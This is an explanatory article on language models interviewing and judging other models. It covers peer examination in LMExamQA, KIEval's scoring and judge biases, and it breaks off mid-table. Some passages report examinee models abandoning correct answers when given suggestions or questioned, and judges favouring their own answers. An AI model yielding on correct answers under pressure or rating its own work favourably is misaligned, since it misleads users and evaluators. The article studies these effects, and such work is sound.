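# AI models as interviewers of other AI models: how the method works and how it biases scores

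## What it means for one model to interview another

In interviewer-style evaluation, one large language model tests another by questioning it. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that every model receives in the same words, scored by counting right answers. In an interview, the questioning model starts from a prepared question, reads the answer and bases its next question on it, as an examiner does in an oral exam. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the interviewer, and other groups have since used model interviewers to test knowledge, programming and safety. Interview scores are harder to interpret because they also depend on the interviewer, and readers usually want to know only about the model being tested.

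### Three roles and a short interview

The interviewer asks the questions, the examinee answers them, and the judge scores the answers or the whole transcript. Some papers call the interviewer an examiner, interactor or auditor, the examinee a candidate, interviewee or target, and the judge an evaluator. One model can fill more than one role. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 both to write the questions and to evaluate the answers. *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) defines the interviewer and the judge separately, so that several judges can score the same conversation.

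An invented interview starts with a prepared question, called the seed question: if a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%, where does the price end up? The examinee answers that it is back where it began. The interviewer gives feedback by asking what amount the second 20% applies to, and invites another try. The examinee corrects itself and says that the price is 4% lower. The interviewer then asks a follow-up question, written in response to that answer, about whether the customer would pay less if the cut came before the rise. The examinee says yes, which is wrong because 0.8 × 1.2 and 1.2 × 0.8 are both 0.96. The judge then reads the exchange and must give it a numerical score.

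The examinee's score depends on the scoring rule. It gets zero out of two if only unaided answers count, and one out of two if an answer after one hint counts in full. A judge might also reasonably mark down the corrected answer, since the follow-up suggests that the examinee fixed the sum without understanding why the fix worked.

A fixed benchmark would have stopped at the first answer and recorded an error. A judge that only grades finished answers, an arrangement known as LLM-as-a-judge, could have given some credit for sensible reasoning, but it would not have revealed that a hint was enough to fix the arithmetic, or that the understanding behind the fix was shallow. Both methods give every examinee the same exam, whereas an interview changes with the examinee's answers. An examinee that said "4% lower" straight away would have received no hint and probably a different follow-up.

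### Why interview at all

Contamination occurs when the examinee's training data contains test questions or their answers. It inflates benchmark scores, and the owners of a public benchmark can do little to prevent it. An examinee is much less likely to have memorised questions that an interviewer writes during the interview. This protection is only partial, because many interviews take their seed questions from public benchmarks and only the follow-ups are new. Shi and colleagues add that an interviewer working from its own knowledge tends to stay close to its first question. Their interviewer therefore looks up related passages in the benchmark's reference texts, moving from one named entity to a neighbouring one, and writes new questions from those passages.

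Follow-up questions also help to separate recall from understanding. Yu and colleagues designed their interviews mainly for this purpose. Each interview starts with a benchmark question and moves on to the knowledge behind it, so an examinee that has only memorised the answer will not get much further than the first question.

Some behaviour exists only in conversation. Shi and colleagues gave the models they tested written suggestions based on their earlier answers, without revealing the correct ones, and then asked the same questions again. On MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the model Qwen3 started at 63.65%. After the suggestions, it changed wrong answers to right ones on 17.49% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 11.07%. A single-turn test would have measured only the 63.65% and missed that suggestions could lead the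 model to abandon so many correct answers. In medicine, the conversation can be the task itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had models play a physician who must draw the relevant facts out of a simulated patient over four turns, which no list of exam questions quite reproduces.

### Choosing the interviewer

An interviewer first needs to know the subject, because otherwise it can neither write a useful follow-up nor recognise a wrong answer. Where researchers do not trust the model to have this knowledge, they can supply it. Shi and colleagues do so through retrieval. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, the interviewer has the correct solution to each programming task while it gives hints. Yu and colleagues instead test the judge on the benchmark beforehand and keep only the questions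 it answers correctly. This makes the marking more trustworthy, but it also removes the questions that are too hard for the judge, which may be the ones that matter most for a strong examinee.

The interviewer also has to follow instructions. It must stay on topic, stop when the rules require it, and give hints without giving away the answer. If it leaks solutions, the score partly reflects the interviewer's own ability.

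Independence from the examinee's developer matters because models from one developer tend to share training data and style. Ansari and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and had Mistral Small 3.1 play the patient so that no examinee would talk to a model from its own developer. Mistral Small 3.1 has only 24 billion parameters, so choosing an independent interviewer can mean accepting a less capable one. The same concern about independence applies to judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges that never score their own output but do score the output of models from their own family.

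Interviewing also takes more computation than a fixed benchmark. A benchmark of 200 questions requires 200 calls to a model, one for each answer. Five rounds of interview on each of 200 seed questions require up to 1,000 answers, plus roughly as many new questions and as many judgments, for a total of up to about 3,000 calls. Each call also has to process a transcript that grows with every round.

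Finally, other people should be able to rerun the test, so the interviewer's version must be fixed. Yu and colleagues name a dated release of GPT-4, fix the random seed and turn off random word sampling. A dated release helps only as long as the company keeps serving it. A model with downloadable weights is safer in this respect, though it may be weaker in the others.

### Four ways an interviewer can change a score

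A model that writes a test may write one that suits itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages for translation into English from four languages with little training text, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated all the passages. The researchers scored the translations with a separate metric to isolate the effect of the passages. On average, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 of a place higher on its own test than on its rivals' tests, probably because its passages reflect its own habits of wording, which it translates better than its rivals do. *Silencer* (2025) also treats a model's bias in writing benchmarks as separate from its bias in judging answers.

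Xu and colleagues measured the bias in translation rather than interviews, and they chose languages in which the models differ most. On well-resourced languages, all three models score near the maximum, which makes the bias hard to measure. The direction of the effect therefore probably carries over to interviews better than its size does.

The help an interviewer gives can favour one examinee over another. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) builds such help into the procedure as feedback. When Shi and colleagues let models retry MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after receiving suggestions, GPT-4.1 rose from 84.97% to 92.44% and the weaker GLM4-Flash rose from 80.09% to 92.82%. This erased a gap of almost five points. Both sets of scores are legitimate, but the first measures what a model knows unaided and the second measures what it can do with help. Some of the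 gain may also come simply from having a second attempt.

An interviewer may ask harder questions after a good answer and easier ones after a bad one. Shi and colleagues use an explicit rule for this. A correct answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one and 2 on a hard one, or 1.5 if the benchmark has no difficulty labels. Questions come in batches of three, and the average score over all questions so far sets the difficulty of the next batch. An average of up to 0.5 leads to easy questions, above 0.5 and up to 1 to medium ones, and above 1 to hard ones. For example, if the questions are unlabelled, an examinee that gets the first three right averages 1.5 and moves on to hard questions. With two right it averages 1 and gets medium questions, and with one right it averages 0.5 and gets easy ones.

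A single lucky guess by the examinee, or a single mistake by the judge, can change the questions that follow. Because better examinees get harder questions, a plain percentage of correct answers would understate how well they did. The extra points for hard questions are meant to offset this, but they work only as well as the weights match the real differences in difficulty. If the interviewer chooses the next question without a written rule, there are no weights to check.

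When the interviewer is also the judge, it can bias scores through how it marks, and this is the most researched route. Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. To distinguish it from a legitimate preference for thorough answers, *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed judges a padded version of an answer beside the original. Three of the five judges preferred the padded version, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, while Claude slightly preferred the original, at −0.12.

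Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers, or answers in its own style, above equally good ones. A strong model that gives its own answers high marks may be right, so *Play Favorites* (2025) warns against inferring bias from a judge's scores without an outside measure of quality. Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. The difference averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Naming the model that wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller, so anonymity evidently doesn't prevent it. When the same models ranked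 whole conversations with the simulated patient, the difference was only 0.53 to 0.62 of a place, and the length of the conversation made no clear difference.

A judge that cannot answer a hard question correctly may prefer its own wrong answer because it misses the mistake, not because the answer is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to pick its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from an equally capable model. The fixed-answer method does not obviously remove this problem, since a judge can miss mistakes in its own answers that outside judges would catch. The distinction matters more for understanding why judges err than for ranking models, because the judge's own model gets the extra marks either way.

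### Ability, interviewer and chance

A rough formula helps to keep these effects apart. For examinee *i* and interviewer *j*, the observed score is

$$S_{ij} = A_i + Q_{ij} + H_{ij} + R_{ij} + M_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *A* is the examinee's ability, *Q* the effect of the questions asked, *H* the effect of help, *R* the effect of the interviewer's reactions to earlier answers, *M* the effect of the marking, and *ε* the chance variation between repeat interviews with the same two models.

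Part of each effect is the same for every examinee. An interviewer that asks hard questions or marks strictly gives everyone lower scores, a tendency called severity. Differences in severity mean that scores from different interviewers can't be compared directly, but severity doesn't distort a ranking in which every examinee had the same interviewer. Rankings are distorted by the part of each effect that depends on the pairing of interviewer and examinee, such as a hint that one examinee can use and another cannot.

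The plus signs are a simplification, because the effects can influence each other. For example, a marking error can change the next question. Xu and colleagues found that the effects of writing and marking a test compounded. When each model did both, its advantage on its own test rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a place.

The numbers in the following table are invented. Examinee A is four points better than examinee B. Interviewer X asks both examinees hard questions and treats them alike. Interviewer Y belongs to the same family as B, asks about topics that suit B, gives hints that B uses well, and asks A harder questions after A starts well.

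| Interviewer | Examinee | Ability | Questions | Help | Reaction | Marking | Chance | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 70 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 65 |
| X | B | 66 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 59 |
| Y | A | 70 | −1 | +2 | −2 | 0 | +1 | 70 |
| Y | B | 66 | +2 | +5 | 0 | +3 | −1 | 75 |

Suppose interviewer X scores model A six points above model B, while interviewer Y scores B five points above A. Correcting for how harshly each interviewer marks does not resolve the disagreement, because adding the same amount to both of X's scores leaves A ahead. Such a reversal is plausible, since when the three models in the translation study both wrote and marked the test, each ranked itself first.

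None of Y's four effects favours B by more than three points, which is less than A's real lead, so no single effect could have reversed the order, but together they do. Bringing in an impartial judge to do the marking would take three points off B's score, but B would still win by 72 to 70.

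## GPT-4 as examiner, and four models examining each other

In June 2023, Bai and colleagues proposed that the model marking the answers should also write the questions. They had first tried GPT-4 only as a judge, using it to mark answers by LLaMA-13B, an early model from Meta, to 100 questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of Google searches. GPT-4 got 18 of the 100 judgments wrong. For example, LLaMA-13B answered that the United States stopped printing two-dollar bills in 1966. The human annotators accepted this, but GPT-4 marked it wrong because its own answer was that printing had never officially ended. GPT-4 also marked LLaMA-13B right when it wrongly named ShakeAlert as the first earthquake early warning system.

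The researchers attributed these errors to gaps in GPT-4's knowledge, which a judge can avoid by asking only about things it knows. To check this, they had GPT-4 answer 100 of its own questions, and human experts found every answer correct. Zero errors in 100 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. The check also tested whether GPT-4 could answer the questions, whereas the pilot had tested the different skill of marking someone else's answers. Like Yu and colleagues' question filter, this solution also leaves out whatever is too hard for the judge.

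### The exam and its marks

The LMExamQA dataset contains 10,000 questions written by GPT-4, 10 on each of 1,000 subject areas from Google Trends. About 22% of them ask for a fact, compared with 78% in Natural Questions. About 43% ask for an explanation and 35% for analysis, such as a comparison or a discussion of consequences.

The interviewer marked the answers without an answer key and was prompted to treat its own answer as the truth. It gave each answer one to three points each for accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness, and an overall score from 1 to 5. Most published results are percentages of answers that got a 5, or "full marks". GPT-4 also ranked the eight examinees on each question by repeatedly choosing the better of two answers.

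To check these marks, Bai and colleagues had people score 300 answers. GPT-4's scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.633 with the human scores, where 1 means the same order. The best of the older automatic measures, which count overlaps with a reference text or compare its meaning, reached 0.318. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 85.3% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. But the annotators' worksheet included GPT-4's own answer to each question, which may have drawn their scores towards GPT-4's.

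Full marks depended heavily on how an examinee phrased its answers. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B with extra training on 70,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT. Such training teaches a model how to answer far more than it teaches new facts. The rate of full marks rose from 83.9% for LLaMA-13B to 89.9% for Vicuna-13B on factual questions, and from 38.1% to 98.3% on analysis questions. LLaMA-13B had five worked examples in its prompt to help it, and Vicuna-13B had none.

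Scores this high also make it hard to tell good examinees apart. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of all questions and Vicuna on 96.5%, but in direct comparisons GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer better 68% of the time.

### Follow-ups after correct answers

For the second round, the researchers randomly selected 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that had received full marks, and GPT-4 wrote a follow-up question for each. In one example, Flan-T5, a model from Google, correctly names silicon as the main material for semiconductors. GPT-4 then asks what the advantages of silicon are, and Flan-T5 replies that it is a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element on Earth.

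The examinee saw each new question without the earlier conversation, because most models of the time could not handle multi-turn conversations. GPT-4 did not offer hints or retries; Kim and colleagues later added both to the procedure. The cost of GPT-4 limited the interviews to two rounds.

ChatGPT got full marks on 100% of the follow-ups, Vicuna on 92.4% and LLaMA-65B on 53.2%. LLaMA-65B's score was likely to fall somewhat even if the follow-ups were no harder, because they were asked only after questions on which it had got full marks. Some full marks come from a lucky answer or a generous judgment, and neither carries over to the next question. Suppose that a model gets full marks on 60% of questions at a certain difficulty, and that researchers ask a new question of equal difficulty after each success. If success on one question doesn't predict success on the next, the model will score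 about 60% on the new questions, a drop of 40 points that only reflects how the researchers chose the starting questions. If knowing one fact about a topic makes knowing another more likely, the score should land somewhere between 60% and 100%.

Selection can't explain why the models that lacked conversational training fell below their overall scores from the first round. LLaMA-65B had scored 62.9% on the full set of questions, and it now scored lower than that on topics where it had just succeeded. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to more complicated questions, and a change in the type of question alone may explain most of it. In all four follow-ups they print, a request for a fact becomes a request for an explanation or a comparison. The last column of the table estimates what each model would have scored if every follow-up had been of the explanation or analysis type, in the same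 proportions as in LMExamQA and no harder than the questions there.

| Examinee | First round, all questions (%) | Follow-ups (%) | Estimate without factual questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 62.9 | 53.2 | 56 |
| LLaMA-13B | 54.3 | 43.1 | 46 |
| GLM-130B | 33.3 | 18.6 | 26 |
| Flan-T5 | 26.0 | 15.1 | 16 |
| BLOOMZ | 25.5 | 17.5 | 17 |
| Flan-UL2 | 24.8 | 17.0 | 14 |

For five of the six models, the estimate is within about three points of the real score. The sixth, GLM-130B, scored clearly below its estimate. A correct first answer also seems to have given these models little advantage on the follow-up. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that models know isolated facts where a person would know the surrounding topic.

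The first-round scores in the table come from prompts with five worked examples. LLaMA-65B scored 38.5% without the examples, and its 53.2% would be a rise from that score.

### Four models examine each other

To rely less on one interviewer's knowledge and preferences, Bai and colleagues tried what they call peer examination. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Vicuna-13B each wrote 100 deliberately difficult questions across 20 subject areas and marked the other three chatbots' answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks.

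| Examinee | Claude's exam | ChatGPT's exam | Bard's exam | Vicuna's exam | Average | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | – | 98 | 100 | 96 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| ChatGPT | 41 | – | 100 | 95 | 78.7 | 98.9 |
| Bard | 41 | 99 | – | 92 | 77.3 | 97.8 |
| Vicuna | 42 | 98 | 99 | – | 79.7 | 99.3 |

Claude's simple average is more than 18 points above the next model's, but nearly all of that lead comes from Claude being the only model that didn't take Claude's exam. As interviewer, Claude gave full marks to only 41–42% of answers, which pulled down the other three models' averages, while Bard gave full marks to 99–100%. Without Claude's exam, the averages are 98.5 for Vicuna, 98.0 for Claude, 97.5 for ChatGPT and 95.5 for Bard.

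Bai and colleagues correct for this by converting each score to a percentage of the highest score in the same exam. Vicuna's 42 was the highest score in Claude's exam, so it becomes 100. Its 98 in ChatGPT's exam, where the highest score was 99, becomes 99.0, and its 99 in Bard's exam stays at 99, for an average of 99.3. The same calculation gives Claude 99.7, ChatGPT 98.9 and Bard 97.8.

This puts Vicuna second, which is odd, because it came last when the models compared answers in pairs. That ranking ran Claude, ChatGPT, Bard, Vicuna, and it matched the order on a popular leaderboard based on human votes. (Vicuna did no judging in the pairwise test, because its verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.)

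Vicuna's second place depends on a single answer. If Claude had given full marks to 41 of Vicuna's answers instead of 42, the top score in Claude's exam would have been 41, ChatGPT's rescaled average would have risen to 99.7, and Vicuna would have dropped to third.

The method of correction also matters. Another method assumes that each score is the sum of an examinee's level and an interviewer's leniency, and finds the values that best fit all twelve scores. The resulting levels are 84.0 for Claude, 83.7 for ChatGPT, 83.3 for Vicuna and 82.7 for Bard. Only 1.4 points separate the best from the worst, and each exam had just 100 questions. The safest reading is that the full-mark scores, after correcting for severity, don't distinguish these four models.

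### Hard questions or strict marking?

Models scored low when Claude examined them, but the table doesn't show why. Bai and colleagues attribute the low scores to strict marking, particularly of coherence. However, each interviewer wrote its own questions, so Claude may have asked harder ones.

A model from educational testing makes the difficulty precise. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this model, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings by language models. For an answer of quality *θ* to a question of difficulty *δ*, marked by a judge of severity *α*, the log-odds of receiving mark *k* rather than the mark just below it are

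$$\ln\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

where *τ* is the threshold between the two marks. In peer examination, only Claude ever marks answers to Claude's questions. Raise the difficulty of all those questions by some amount, lower Claude's severity by the same amount, and every prediction stays as it was. No amount of data from this design can separate the two. For that, several judges have to mark answers to the same questions.

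Claude's three examinees scored 41, 41 and 42. These close scores weakly suggest strict marking rather than hard questions, because hard questions usually spread scores out.

Later researchers did have several judges mark the same work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark the same 977 Portuguese exam essays. The most and least severe judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, a gap due to the marking alone. All 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so checking correlation would not have revealed the difference in severity. Severity also changed by up to 133 points when a company updated its model.

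A gap of 219 in 1,000 is much smaller than the gap between Claude and Bard, but percentages of full marks exaggerate differences in strictness. If one interviewer gives every answer a 5 and another gives every answer a 4, they differ by only one point on the scale, but their shares of full marks are 100% and zero. Strict marking could therefore explain all of Claude's low scores, though this doesn't prove that it did.

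Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, ran a version of peer examination that avoids the problem. Each of 12 models wrote 35 questions and answered all 420. Every model then marked every other model's answers, which gave 55,440 judgments, excluding self-ratings. The judges again differed markedly in severity, but correcting for this barely changed the ranking. No model moved more than one place with one correction method, or more than two with another.

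This is because each examinee in this study was judged by 11 of the 12 judges, all except itself, and answered the same questions as everyone else, whereas each examinee in the 2023 study skipped one of the four interviewers and all of that interviewer's questions.

### The interviewer's taste in answers and questions

Bai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 favours a particular style. They had ChatGPT paraphrase answers by Vicuna "using more eloquent language", at about the same length and without new information. Human annotators picked out 100 paraphrases that were as good as the originals. GPT-4 then compared each paraphrase with its original and preferred ChatGPT's wording more often.

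The content is the same on both sides, so the preference can't simply reflect better answers. But this doesn't show that GPT-4 was favouring its own model family. The instruction asked for eloquence, and GPT-4 may prefer eloquent prose whoever writes it. Paraphrases by Claude or Bard under the same instruction would have helped to settle this. More recent evidence does point to favouritism within families. *Who Judges Matters* found it in all four model families it tested, and linked much of it to the probability the judge assigns to an answer's wording.

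Models also differ in the questions they write. Bai and colleagues converted the four interviewers' questions into numerical vectors that represent their meaning and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Questions on the same subject sat together, but within a subject each interviewer's questions were distributed differently. This is a good reason to use more than one question writer. It is weaker evidence of unfairness, because the map doesn't show whether any model benefits from the differences.

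The newer measurements are fairly reassuring on that point, at least in English. Margalit and colleagues compared the scores each model received from its peers on its own questions with its scores on other models' questions. On average, models scored 0.039 points higher on their own questions, on a ten-point scale. Individual models varied much more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower.

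Xu and colleagues' translation study found that models do better on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers repeated the exercise with open-ended prompts, this time having each model both write the prompts and mark the answers. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 ranked themselves about where their rivals ranked them, while GPT-4.1 ranked itself 0.2 places higher than its rivals did. In Bemba, all three ranked themselves higher than their rivals did, by between 0.18 and 0.39 places. The researchers attribute this to models writing varied text in languages they know well and falling back on a few habitual patterns in the others.

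Having more models write questions broadens an exam less than one might expect. In the study by Margalit and colleagues, several of the 12 models wrote the same well-known puzzles, sometimes word for word, and the 420 questions contained only 346 distinct tasks.

### Does pooling cancel the biases?

Bard and Claude judged the same paraphrases differently from GPT-4, and the combined verdict was more balanced. Bai and colleagues concluded that peer examination evens out individual biases, which later work has only partly confirmed. The claim still matters because evaluators continue to pool models, for instance by using panels of auditor and judge models from several companies in the safety tool Petri.

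The early follow-up studies were encouraging. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge, showed less bias towards any member's own family, and cost less than a seventh as much. *PRE* (2024), which copies academic peer review and makes judges pass a qualifying exam, claims only that it reduces bias "to some extent".

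In *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025), 12 open models take turns writing questions, and all of them answer and judge. Their joint ranking correlated at 0.78 with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.61 when a single model judged. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using all the judges raised the correlation only from 0.59 to 0.63. Models that score well get more weight as judges, and Loi and colleagues warn that this could create an "echo chamber" in which models reward each other's weaknesses.

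Pooling scores from several judges offsets their biases only when those biases differ, because a shared bias remains in the average. Peer examination is particularly vulnerable to shared mistakes because each interviewer treats its own answer as the truth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, which inflates the scores of models less accurate than itself. Shared mistakes may explain some of the near-perfect marks from ChatGPT and Bard in 2023.

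A formula from survey statistics shows how much a panel loses when its judges make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 people as the standard. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single judge matched the panel on one dataset and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others.

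Kohli sees no contradiction with the earlier success of panels. A panel easily beats its average member, but beating its best member is harder. When evaluators don't know in advance which judge is best, as is often the case, a panel is still a sensible precaution.

Better judges still share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that using judges from different model families does not make their errors independent when they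 all work from the same prompt.

These studies count wrong verdicts, which are not quite the same as a preference for a certain style. A model's preference for its own answers is at least partly specific to that model, so excluding self-ratings and adding other judges should reduce its effect. Margalit and colleagues saw signs of this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where peer ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the models' true accuracy, compared with only 0.54 for self-ratings. Pooling will not remove a preference for long answers, because many judges share it.

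Hossain and colleagues suggest testing a panel for shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on it. They also tried adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, which made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

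## KIEval: separating the questioner from the judge

Peer examination could not separate the effects of hard questions from those of strict marking. KIEval, which Yu and colleagues published in February 2024, assigns questioning and marking to separate roles, an "interactor" and an "evaluator". If a second evaluator marks the same interview transcript, any difference between the two evaluators' scores must come from the marking.

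In the main experiments, however, GPT-4 was both interviewer and judge, with a separate prompt for each role. The example command in Yu and colleagues' released code also takes only one OpenAI model name. Separate prompts still have some value, because the interviewer never sees the marks and so can't adjust its questions to them. But both roles share GPT-4's gaps in knowledge. If GPT-4 has a fact wrong, it can build a question on the error and then mark down an examinee that corrects it.

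### How an interview runs

Each interview starts with a multiple-choice question from a public benchmark. The examinee's answer earns no marks, but the interviewer reads it and writes a first question of its own. The examinee replies, the judge marks the reply, and the interviewer reads the conversation so far and asks the next question. This goes on for up to five rounds.

In each round, the judge scores the examinee from one to four on accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, writing a short comment before each score. It then gives an overall score on the same scale. It can also end the interview if the examinee goes off topic, repeats itself, gives an empty reply, breaks the rules or slips into another role.

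The prompt instructs the interviewer to stay neutral and not to teach, but it also warns twice that the examinee is likely to be wrong, regardless of its answer. This warning is mostly false for a good examinee. GPT-3.5, for example, correctly answers 82.3% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark. An examinee that abandons a correct answer under questioning can lose marks for accuracy and for coherence, which includes consistency with earlier statements. KIEval therefore probably measures firmness as well as knowledge.

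### Weighting the rounds

The final score is a weighted mean in which early rounds count for more:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-i/n}$$

Here *s* is the mark in round *i* and *n* is the number of rounds. Over five rounds the weights are 0.819, 0.670, 0.549, 0.449 and 0.368, so the first round counts 2.2 times as much as the last. Suppose an examinee gets a 1 in one round and a 4 in each of the others. Its score is 3.14 if the 1 comes first and 3.61 if it comes last, while a plain average would be 3.40 either way.

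KIEval gives early rounds more weight, but there is a case for favouring later ones. The method is meant to separate recall from understanding, and a memorised answer is likely to help most in the first follow-up, which is closest to the benchmark question.

Yu and colleagues also don't say how to count the rounds an examinee misses when the judge ends the interview early. Suppose an examinee scores 4, 4 and 1 in the first three rounds and the judge then stops the interview. If the formula covers only those three rounds, the final score is 3.31. If the two missing rounds count as 1 each, it is 2.56, and if they count as zero, it is 2.28. The choice matters most for weak examinees. On C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, MPT-7B lasted only 3.52 rounds on average.

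The conversion from marks to published scores, which run up to 100, is equally unclear. Expressing the mean mark as a percentage of four would make 25 the lowest possible score, whereas mapping a mark of 1 to zero would make every gap between examinees a third larger than under the first method.

### How a bad start carries forward

Early answers also matter for reasons other than the weights. The interviewer sees the examinee's benchmark answer, so that answer shapes the questions that follow even though it isn't scored. A poor reply can also end the interview before the examinee can recover.

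The judge's input includes its own earlier verdicts whenever it marks a new reply. Under its prompt, the overall mark must reflect the whole interview, not just the latest round. A mistake in round one can therefore lower the overall mark in rounds two to five as well, and the weighted mean then counts the same mistake several times.

Earlier marks can also influence a judge that should ignore them. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models mark 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which was really a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower marks on average, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither asking the judge to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the extra information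 reduced the effect.

KIEval's judge differs somewhat in that its earlier marks are real and belong to other replies by the same examinee, so they are some evidence of how good that examinee is. The earlier replies may also push the new mark in the opposite direction from the earlier marks, since an average reply can look worse after an excellent one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separates these two influences and finds that the recorded outcomes of past cases and the facts of those cases move a model's decision in opposite directions. KIEval's judge sees both the marks and the replies, so even the direction of the net effect is uncertain.

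The effect may not fade as the interview goes on. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's judgments, found that the position of the biased turns in the conversation made no difference. Yu and colleagues did not test KIEval for the effect directly, which would mean having one judge mark the same transcripts with and without its earlier verdicts.

### Questions beyond the judge's knowledge

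Yu and colleagues keep only the seed questions that both the interviewer and the judge can answer. This filter doesn't cover the follow-up questions, although all the scores come from replies to those. An interviewer or judge that can explain why an option is correct may still be wrong about something that comes up in round four. It can also pass the filter by guessing among the options.

The filter also hides any knowledge the examinee has that the judge lacks. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, the judge can answer 80. For simplicity, the examinees' scores depend only on the seed questions.

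| Examinee | Correct among the judge's 80 | Correct among the other 20 | Score on all 100 (%) | Score after the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the judge | 76 | 4 | 80 | 95 |
| Different from the judge | 64 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| Stronger than the judge | 76 | 20 | 96 | 95 |

The strongest examinee can answer 16 more questions than the one that resembles the judge, but the filter gives them the same score. It also separates two examinees by 15 points even though they can answer the same number of questions. The filter therefore probably favours models from the judge's own family, even if the marking is fair.

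A stronger examinee could do worse than this in a real interview. The interviewer is unlikely to ask about things it doesn't know, so the examinee has few chances to show that it knows more. If the examinee brings up such knowledge unprompted, the judge may mistake a correct statement for an error, and the score then partly measures agreement with the judge.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a judge more capable than the examinee. This was reasonable for GPT-4 and the seven models they tested, but it fails when the same release of GPT-4 is used to evaluate a current leading model. A newer interviewer and judge would fix that, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones, and there is no stronger model to judge the best one available at the time.

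With an answer key, a judge could grade answers to seed questions it can't answer itself, but follow-up questions have no key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also examines errors that judges make because of their own knowledge, even when they have a reference answer.

Shi and colleagues criticise KIEval for relying entirely on the interviewer's own knowledge. Their interviewer uses reference texts, which they tested by replacing the related passages with random ones from the same collection. GLM4-Flash's gain from the interviewer's suggestions on medical questions then fell from 12.7 points to 8.5, so the choice of text matters. But the comparison doesn't include an interviewer that writes follow-ups without any texts, as KIEval's does. It also measures how useful the suggestions are rather than how accurate the scores are.

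### Seven models and a check against people

Yu and colleagues interviewed seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, C-Eval, ARC-Easy (simpler science questions than ARC-Challenge's), MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and HellaSwag (which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene). The table gives averages over all five.

| Examinee | Benchmark accuracy (%) | KIEval score |
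|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.1 | 92.1 |
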